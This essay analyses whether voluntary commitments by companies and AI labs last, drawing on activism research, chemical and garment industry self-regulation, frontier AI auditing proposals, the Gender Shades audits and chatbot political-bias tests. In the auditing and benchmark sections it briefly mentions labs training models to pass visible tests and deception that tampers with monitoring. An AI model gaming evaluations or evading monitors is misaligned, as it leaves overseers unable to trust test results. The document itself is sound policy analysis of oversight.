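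King's explanation for the effect resembles the story from the banks. In Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), he says that firms have to hire experts, often former activists, to write their responsibility reports, which may run to 200 or 300 pages. Nike long denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After campus protests, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and began auditing the factories. In 2001 it set up a board committee and published its first report. It later became one of the firms in its industry most willing to agree to activists' proposals.

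However, a firm can agree to a proposal without carrying it out, and McDonnell and colleagues leave open how far the firms' effects on the world improved. They found no significant improvement in adopters' social responsibility ratings from an outside agency, compared with those of other firms. They use this to argue that the adopters' new openness was not just the result of becoming more responsible in general. A pessimist could reply that the firms had learned to get on with activists without behaving any better. The ratings don't settle the matter, because many were missing and a year or so may be too short for them to reflect better conduct.

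Newer research shows that pressure can change performance with or without a committee or report in between. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2026) studied 2,500 campaigns against US firms. Campaigns that began before a firm's annual meeting improved its environmental and social performance and made shareholder proposals more likely to succeed. Those timed for the meeting won publicity but had little immediate influence.

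A firm that gives in to critics may also attract more demands. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists are more likely to target the most receptive and most resistant firms than those in between. Repeated demands could push a willing firm to concede more, but they also give its rivals a reason to avoid attention.

### The labs' version

Anthropic has made the best-known version of this argument about AI. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major lab. In it, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. In a later version, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would be a "prototype" for other companies and might inform regulators.

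Anthropic (2026) has since explained how it expected the policy to work. Its staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and so develop them faster. Rivals would introduce similar policies, and companies would then compete to have better safeguards instead of cutting them to save time and money. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Eventually the promises might become industry standards or shape laws.

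Anthropic thinks both parts worked to some extent. To meet its own standard, it built filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so, and several governments now require something similar.

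The filters are a change in conduct, although the claim that the policy prompted them comes from Anthropic. Its influence on other labs is harder to judge because governments were also asking for safety policies. Britain asked leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. A published framework also doesn't show that a rival changed its conduct, so Anthropic's better evidence is that some companies have installed similar filters against biological weapons.

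### The cost of retreat

Put as an argument, the hopeful view has four premises.

1. A lab publishes a standard clear enough for others to tell when it falls short.
2. Staff, customers or critics hold the lab to it.
3. Abandoning the standard would cost the lab more than meeting it.
4. Rivals match the standard so as not to look worse.

If all four hold, one lab's promise should raise standards across the industry. Clarity has already proved hard to achieve. Anthropic found that its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It is hard for critics to accuse a lab of ignoring a threshold when nobody can tell whether its model has crossed it.

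The weakest premise, though, is that retreating hurts a firm. McDonnell and colleagues found that no firm gave up its committee or report, but these cost a large company little to keep, so the finding is weaker evidence that a firm would keep a promise to delay a profitable product. Their data also end in 2009, and the banks' later history is less encouraging. In March 2024, Jessop, Binnie and Kerber reported in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* that four of the biggest US banks had left the Principles, including Citi, which had helped to found the group after campaigners targeted the bank.

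All four said the principles would continue to inform their work. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* questioned whether they would keep following the policies after leaving the group. If they do, the staff and routines they built may have outlasted the promise, and the hopeful view would be partly right even here.

Banks' climate promises did not hold either. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported that six of Wall Street's biggest banks had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December and early January. Because they left within weeks of each other, none stood out as worse than its rivals. By then Republican politicians were also attacking banks for their climate policies, so staying had drawbacks too.

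The same thing could happen among AI labs. When Anthropic replaced some of its firm promises with public but non-binding goals in 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

The hopeful view would be false if labs could withdraw important promises, and stop doing what they had promised, without losing customers, staff or standing. One could test this by comparing a lab with its rivals in the year after a withdrawal, to see whether more of its researchers left, customers cancelled contracts, or outside reviewers lowered its grades. Angry posts alone would not count as serious harm. Growth in sales wouldn't prove that the withdrawal did no harm, since the lab might have grown faster if it had kept its word.

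Much also depends on how a lab words its promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy, including when other labs did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that the policy had read as an unconditional commitment. Critics could still quote the old promise against Anthropic, but the company could respond by citing the clause that allowed revisions.

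## The view that adoption lasts only where outsiders can check and punish

People who hold the third view think a promise is really tested when keeping it would delay a product or lose a sale. They expect a company to keep its promise then only if someone outside can see what it is doing and punish it for backing out.

In its simplest form, the argument compares what a lab saves by dropping a safety practice with what it can expect to lose. Suppose a lab would save $20 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and would lose $50 million in fines and cancelled contracts if outsiders found out. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected loss is only $5 million and skipping the tests pays. It stops paying once the chance rises above 40%. Because the expected loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, outsiders need both a way to inspect the lab and a way to punish it.

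This makes companies sound more calculating than they often are. But sociologists reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone was cheating.

### Decoupling

Organisations have many departments, policies and procedures that have little effect on daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that an organisation gains trust, money and some legal protection by having whatever people expect a proper organisation to have. A safety department makes a company look responsible whether or not it prevents accidents. But the expected procedures often get in the way of the work or conflict with each other, so the organisation keeps them on paper and lets its staff work differently. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

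Meyer and Rowan argued that decoupled organisations tend to keep their goals vague and avoid collecting figures on their results. In one of their examples, hospitals make it their goal to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan also predicted that such organisations would try to minimise inspection, since it would expose the gap between policy and practice. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often help them by accepting credentials at face value, because that is easier than inspecting.

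None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who trusted each other to do their jobs often did them well, and they took no position on whether decoupling was bad for society overall. They thought decoupling was less likely where outsiders could easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but showing that a school has produced a defective graduate is much harder. AI models seem to fall in between, because users notice many of a chatbot's mistakes but can't easily tell whether it has a dangerous ability that nobody has yet brought out.

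Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that a policy can fail to serve its purpose even when staff follow it. A lab that promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, then skips the test, has a gap between policy and practice. If it runs the test every time but uses questions too easy to reveal anything, it follows the policy and still has a gap between means and ends. Bromley and Powell think growing demands for transparency have made this second gap the more common and more serious one. Organisations respond by adding staff and reforms to monitor activities whose value nobody can establish, which takes resources away from their main goals.

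Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps in a random sample of 200 charities around San Francisco. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some directors believed fervently in planning, while others had trouble putting their plans into practice. Funders often required a plan, so a charity could have a good reason to write one that had little to do with how it meant to help people.

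Bromley and colleagues also draw on the accounting scholar Michael Power's observation that organisations facing audits often set up special units to deal with the auditors. The audits take place, but these units keep them at a distance from the organisation's main work. An outside check on an AI lab can therefore itself become a practice that staff carry out faithfully but to little effect.

### When courts accept the paperwork

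American employment law shows how symbolic compliance can satisfy even a court. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it fairly unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When organizations rule* that these became symbols of compliance, first within organisations and then among judges, who had the power to punish employers. Employers thus helped define what obeying the law meant.

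In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman measured how this affected employees by analysing a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the presence of such procedures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without looking at how the procedures worked.

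Some of that correlation may arise because judges who already favour the employer cite its procedures to justify the ruling. Some employers with good procedures presumably did treat their staff fairly. But an employer that ignored its own policy could evidently benefit from having one too. The courts had the power to punish employers but often failed to check whether they followed their policies. A regulator that asked only whether a lab had published a safety framework would make the same mistake.

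### Responsible Care

The best evidence on what happens without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with the Responsible Care program.

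Every member of the association had to join. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, the safe handling of products, and relations with neighbours. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions and no rate at which companies had to cut them. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction", which a company could achieve by phasing out a toxic solvent or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

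Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on advice and on embarrassment at meetings of executives.

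King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the program with non-members. They could do this with data that did not depend on the program, because US law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms over ten years. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the program, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

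A fair comparison had to allow for what each plant made and how big it was. King and Lenox did this in three steps.

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate.
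3. They combined the scores of a firm's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones, and tracked how the firm's score changed from year to year.

Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their branch. After joining, they improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that test depended heavily on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Their data therefore show no sign that Responsible Care made its members cleaner, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

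The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members of the association's program cut their emissions no faster than before it began, while non-members sped up, so the overall fall doesn't show that the program succeeded. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the firms outside it. The reporting law might also explain some of the improvement, since it exposed members and non-members alike.

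Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to address a weakness in that comparison. Firms choose whether to join, and those that expect trouble cutting their pollution may be keener to do so, which would make the program look less effective than it was. The researchers therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. If Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join, and joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the program. The method assumes that cleaning up the New Jersey plant doesn't itself make the Louisiana plant easier to clean up.

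Their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to output on average, and several versions of the analysis showed a rise of 7–9%. The study published in 2013 reported that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel about three and a half years of the industry's usual reductions.

The figures differ partly because the lower one is for air pollution per employee, with the number of employees as a rough stand-in for output, while the 15.9% is for total pollution. But the published study also found a 15.1% rise in pollution relative to output, so the change of measure can't fully explain the gap. That study used a larger sample, of 3,278 plants, and the estimates evidently depend a good deal on the choice of plants and method. It is safer to conclude that the program failed to cut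 its members' pollution than to rely on any exact figure for the harm.

Membership could make a company pollute more if it works as a kind of insurance. A company that belongs to a respected program can point to its membership after an accident, and outsiders find it harder to tell good members from bad ones. Bad members then face less pressure and have less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

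The association brought in outside certification from 2002. Both studies use data from before that change, so they can't show whether it helped. Certification would close the gap between policy and practice if certifiers visited plants and identified companies that were ignoring the codes. It might have less effect on pollution, because a company could follow all 100 or so practices and still emit more than its neighbours.

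### Cases with penalties

The failure of a program without penalties doesn't prove that penalties would have saved it, so King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who says the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close the plant. It had done this only twice, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The threat presumably worked partly because every operator knew about it.

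Nuclear operators also had advantages that AI labs lack. Regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost little business by sharing its safety methods or closing for repairs. There are few leading AI labs, which should make them easier to watch, but they compete intensely.

The clothing industry is a closer match in that respect. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working under voluntary industry codes had visited factories in the building but had not checked its structure. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement. More than 200 brands eventually joined the agreement, which covered about 1,600 factories.

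Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke the agreement. The unions did so twice, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle. By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, the factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the original inspections, although many repairs were late.

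The accord is good evidence that binding terms can produce expensive changes, but it is less clear which terms mattered. A rival group of mostly North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, gave unions no comparable right to enforce its program, yet it reported that its factories had completed about 90% of their repairs. Like the accord, it cut off factories that would not cooperate. Inspection and the threat of losing customers may therefore have mattered more than the right to arbitration.

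What this view predicts depends on what counts as punishment. King and Lenox think "informed outsiders" may be needed to enforce an industry's promises, and their candidates include the press and campaign groups. But if any embarrassment counts as punishment, this view is hard to distinguish from the hopeful one, in which critics shame a company with its own words. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because somebody could always have embarrassed the company. A stricter version would count only losses that an outsider can impose even after the public has lost interest, such as a fine, a lost contract or a closed plant. That version would be wrong if companies regularly kept expensive promises for years without facing any such loss.

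### Auditing the labs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with dozens of authors, applies this view to AI. It proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify what labs say about safety and security, and to judge the labs' practices against relevant standards. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is the former OpenAI policy chief whose institute, AVERI, promotes such audits.

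They propose four levels of assurance, because an audit that can catch a careless lab may miss a dishonest one. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Intentional concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
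| **2. Moderate** | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **3. High** | Several years | All models, and any relevant person, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
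| **4. Very high** | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 the two higher levels were not yet feasible. At the first level, auditors still trust most of what the company tells them, so these audits offer little protection against the deliberate cheating in the arithmetic above.

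Access matters because a lab may have models that the public never sees. Auditors might correctly find that a lab's main chatbot is safe but miss that a less restricted model, used only by its staff, is not. Brundage and his co-authors therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Auditors might work on the lab's premises or on monitored devices to protect its secrets. The lab should not be able to see or influence the tests, because it could then train its models to pass them.

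To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company and require a waiting period before people move between labs and audit firms. Auditors' pay could not depend on the audit's result. At the third level, someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit.

The plan is stronger on checking than on punishing. For enforcement, it relies on the hope that insurers and customers will favour audited labs, and it calls for governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. But it acknowledges that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards to audit against, and mostly require labs to have some kind of policy. A lab could therefore fail an audit and release its model anyway, unless a customer, an insurer or a new law stopped it. There is some evidence on the separate question of whether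 labs fix what outside evaluators find.

### Captured auditors and frozen rules

Auditors can come to serve the companies they check. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients, and fair-trade coffee had a similar problem with a certifier that earned its fees from sales. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few frontier labs. Other professions often treat a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. A firm that audited only frontier labs could hardly stay under that limit.

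Besides the problem of money, outside testing is voluntary for labs, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. In late 2025 only a few hundred people did this kind of evaluation full-time, and many experts own shares in the labs. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if audits became common. They still openly acknowledge the risk of rubber-stamping. They suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by regulators could pay for audits, but concede there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

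They also want an official body to audit the auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of listed US companies. Labs could try to capture this body too, so much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing. Public oversight can also fail. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, US regulators had left much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing.

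Rules can also preserve weak methods. Once a test decides whether a lab may release a model, the lab has a reason to improve its score instead of reducing the danger the test is meant to measure. Standards bodies often take years to revise a test, while AI changes within months. For example, early rules decided which models needed oversight by the computing power used in their initial training. Labs then began to get more of their gains from later training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, which that measure does not count.

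Brundage and his co-authors propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while letting auditors change the methods. This would probably keep the tests more up to date, but a lab could then look for an auditor whose methods suited it. Who chooses and pays the auditor therefore matters more when the audit depends more on the auditor's judgement.

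## Does a published bias audit change the product? Facial analysis and after

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to read a lab's confidential records with its permission. In the best-measured case of a bias complaint changing a product, the auditors had no such access. They tested three companies' software with the same access as any developer and published the error rates. Fifteen months after the first test, one of the auditors repeated it.

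### The audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ offered in April and May 2017.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a more balanced set of photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so a product could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, and they counted the three darkest types as "darker". They also divided the faces by gender, which produced four groups, each with between 21% and 30% of the people.

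The three products were between 88% and 94% accurate overall, but all of them did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product got 20.8% of these women wrong, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained this. The auditors therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Among these, Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women.

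The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, in a paper that did not name them, and published the names in February 2018. The auditors had given rival companies the same test, so each could expect the others to advertise an improvement.

### What the companies fixed

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test, run in August 2018 with the same photographs, which the auditors had not shared with any company. It also covers Amazon and the small facial-recognition firm Kairos, neither of which was in the first audit. The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong.

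| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| **Face++** | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| **Amazon** | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| **Kairos** | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies in the first audit. Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed the gap between groups. IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women but still misclassified about one in six.

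IBM had reported a much lower error rate, about 3.5%, from its own replication of the test. It had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Someone who relied on IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was almost solved.

IBM's copy also points to a weakness in the re-audit. The auditors had kept their photographs private, but the paper described the set in enough detail that a company could rebuild it from parliamentary websites and tune its product to those faces. The improvement might therefore be smaller on photographs of other people, and a second test on new faces would have shown whether it was.

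Microsoft also announced an ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. Alongside these steps, which are the kind pessimists distrust, the companies made a large, measured repair to their products. The repair suited them because it made the products more accurate overall and seems to have come largely from more varied training data. That fits Steinhoff's prediction that companies adopt the parts of a demand that help their business.

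### What Amazon and Kairos add

The results for Amazon and Kairos help rule out industry-wide progress as the reason Microsoft's and Face++'s products improved. Such progress should have improved Amazon's and Kairos's products too, yet in August 2018 both were far behind the other two. Microsoft and Face++ had evidently done something that Amazon and Kairos had not.

But the comparison can't show that being in the audit made the difference. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. If Amazon had started with an error rate of 50% for darker-skinned women, it would have improved by more than IBM did. The two companies are also a weak control group because the auditors chose Amazon for promoting its software to police and Kairos for responding publicly to the first audit. Kairos's error rate was only 5.5 points higher than IBM's.

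The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit caused the changes. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. A company might credit a critic for work it had already planned, and IBM's 66 days is short enough to raise that possibility. Still, the audit very probably sped up the work and directed it towards the people the products served worst.

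No law required the companies to fix their products, and they had made no earlier promise that critics could quote. The case therefore gives little direct support to the idea that a firm's words come to bind it. It fits the third view better, at least loosely, because any outsider could check the product and a customer who disliked the result could buy from a competitor.

### The objection to police use

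Many critics objected to what the software was for, which greater accuracy did not change. Gender Shades also tested how well software guessed someone's gender, which is a different task from recognising who they are, so a company could pass the test and still sell software that led police to the wrong person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

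Trying to fix the bias could also create a new grievance. To make its products work on more kinds of faces, IBM collected a large set of photographs from Flickr. Their licences allowed reuse, but the people in them had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. Fortune (2020) recounts that Rekognition matched 28 of them to criminal mug shots. Amazon disputed the test. Civil-rights groups and some Amazon investors urged the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and a shareholder letter cited the Gender Shades audit, but Amazon refused for two years.

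In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it was giving up facial recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, and on 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was strong regulation based on human rights. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but it took the protests to get Amazon to give up sales. Amazon and Microsoft were also anticipating legislation, which both said they wanted.

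Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason. The ACLU (2021) argued that the dangers of police use were the same as a year earlier. Campaigners also wanted a restriction that a company could not reverse, and Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future called on Congress to pass a federal ban (Common Dreams, 2021).

Amazon's moratorium still exists, but it is narrower than its announcement suggested. The 2020 announcement referred to police use of the company's facial-recognition technology. The current service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bar police departments from using one feature, face comparison, in criminal investigations, but allow them to use it to find missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports, based on archived copies of the terms, that the limit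 to criminal investigations first appeared in late June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found that the FBI was using Amazon's Rekognition in a programme called Project Tyr. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed its moratorium and that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces. The government's description of the project mentions finding nudity, weapons and explosives but not recognising people, so Amazon may well be right. But when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, Amazon did not answer directly.

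Amazon's terms leave the point open. Besides the moratorium on use by "police departments", they contain rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. These agencies must train their staff, have a person check each identification and publicly disclose how they use the system. Either Amazon thinks some agencies fall outside the moratorium, or it is keeping rules ready for when the moratorium ends.

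There is also a dispute about whether Amazon has kept its word abroad. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition, docs differ* describes a British lawsuit in which former Amazon employee Charles Forrest alleged that the company sold Rekognition's facial recognition to UK police. Amazon denied letting police use face comparison.

Microsoft has gone further. Its documentation bars state and local police in the US from using its face service, and bars police anywhere from using it to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras. Biometric Update notes that the company turned down a California police department that wanted to use it this way. Officials can still use the service in emergencies that threaten someone's life and, if the law specifically authorises it, to help prosecute or defend a suspect who has been arrested.

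Microsoft has also retired its general-purpose gender classifier, along with features for guessing emotion and age. IBM no longer makes facial-analysis software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, counts both decisions among the project's effects. Two of the three companies thus repaired the product that the auditors had tested and later dropped it. The original test is also hard to repeat on a new product, because the League has stopped distributing the portraits, many of which European privacy law now protects.

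The moratoria have lasted more than six years without a law to enforce them. This is probably weak evidence that companies keep promises when outsiders can't punish them for breaking them, because Amazon and Microsoft may have had little business to lose. The reporter Joseph Pisani noted in 2021 that most police departments bought face-scanning software from lesser-known firms. If so, the two companies gave up fairly little, and most police forces could keep buying from their usual suppliers, whose conduct the campaigners had not changed.

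### Bias tests for language models

The auditors could mark a gender classifier's answer for each photograph right or wrong, but a chatbot may write a different answer for every user, and people often disagree about which answer is fair. Labs now test for bias themselves and publish results in system cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card, for example, has six pages on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

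BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions. A typical question might describe a young man and an old man who both applied for a job in a computer shop, and ask which of them was bad with computers. The description doesn't contain the answer, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. In another version, the description identifies the young man as the one who struggled, so he is the correct answer despite the stereotype.

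A model can learn to answer BBQ's questions correctly without becoming fair at the tasks people worry about. It might get every question right and still rank an older applicant's CV below a younger one's. A lab that runs BBQ on every model would then have the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described. The questions are also public, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

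The more important difference from Gender Shades is who controls the test. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the faces and the groups, named the companies and decided when to publish. With a system card, the lab makes all these choices, and it usually publishes the card when it releases the model, too late for outsiders to influence the release. There seems to be no well-documented case of a lab delaying or withdrawing a language model because of a poor score on a bias benchmark. A lab may fix a bias during training without telling anyone, but to show this it would have to publish the earlier version's scores too.

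### When the critic is a customer

The complaint that chatbots lean left gained a different kind of backing in July 2025, when Trump's executive order made political neutrality a condition of federal purchasing. Within four months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published tests of political bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* came first, in October. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with different political slants, and scores the model's answers for five kinds of bias, including giving its own opinions, covering one side more fully and inflaming a user who is already angry. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones. It reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its earlier models.

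OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed political bias, according to The Decoder. The figure can be that low even if the model handles heated political questions fairly badly, since most people use ChatGPT for other things. It also depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias. The company developed the test mainly for American English and left out answers that rely on web searches, which people may often get when they ask about current politics.

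Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of six models, including its own and its rivals'. The test uses thousands of prompts, in pairs that make the same request from opposite political sides. For example, one user might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws, and another for an essay against them. If the model writes a full essay for the first user and a few hedged paragraphs for the second, it has not been even-handed. The test also measures how often a model mentions opposing views. It counts refusals too, because a model could treat both sides equally by refusing everyone.

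Which model looks fairer depends on the measure. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. But Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, in 31% of answers compared with 28%, according to eWeek.

Anthropic used a Claude model to grade the answers, which is a reason to suspect bias, although the grader ranked two rivals above Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore partly reflects Anthropic's definition of even-handedness.

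Both tests can also conflict with the order's other principle, truth-seeking. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, and another asks for one arguing that they don't. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would be even-handed, but it would help spread a falsehood. Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce this problem by choosing topics on which reasonable people disagree, but then someone has to decide which topics those are.

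The order is unlikely to explain most of the improvement that OpenAI measured. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after Trump signed the order, so most of the training must already have been done. People had complained about politically slanted chatbots for years, and a company selling to the general public has its own reasons to avoid alienating customers on either side. The order more plausibly affected what the labs chose to measure and publish. Fortune linked Anthropic's test to the new purchasing rules and to a political climate in which accusations of bias had become a business risk.

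Critics of police use of Rekognition asked Amazon to turn away customers, and Amazon agreed only after two years and a national protest movement. The federal government, by contrast, was offering to remain a customer, and the labs could respond by publishing a test and making some adjustments to their models. A buyer can therefore get a quick response even without proving that a product is biased, but the response addresses what the buyer cares about. No comparable buyer was insisting that gender classifiers work equally well for darker-skinned women, so the auditors had to create the pressure by publishing the figures.

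A buyer's power also doesn't guarantee a good measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own test and ran it on their own products, much as IBM did when it reported an error rate of 3.5%. A federal agency that wanted a more reliable measurement could write its own pairs of prompts, keep them secret, and test each model again before renewing the contract.

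## How much openness survives in model documentation and open weights?

The system cards in which labs publish their bias tests go back partly to people who audited facial analysis. Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who each co-wrote one of those audits, were among the nine researchers who proposed the original model card. Eight of the nine gave Google email addresses, so the demand for this documentation came largely from inside the industry.

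### What a model card was for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page card explaining what the model was for, which uses it didn't suit, how the developer had tested it and how well it performed. The intended readers included programmers, corporate buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

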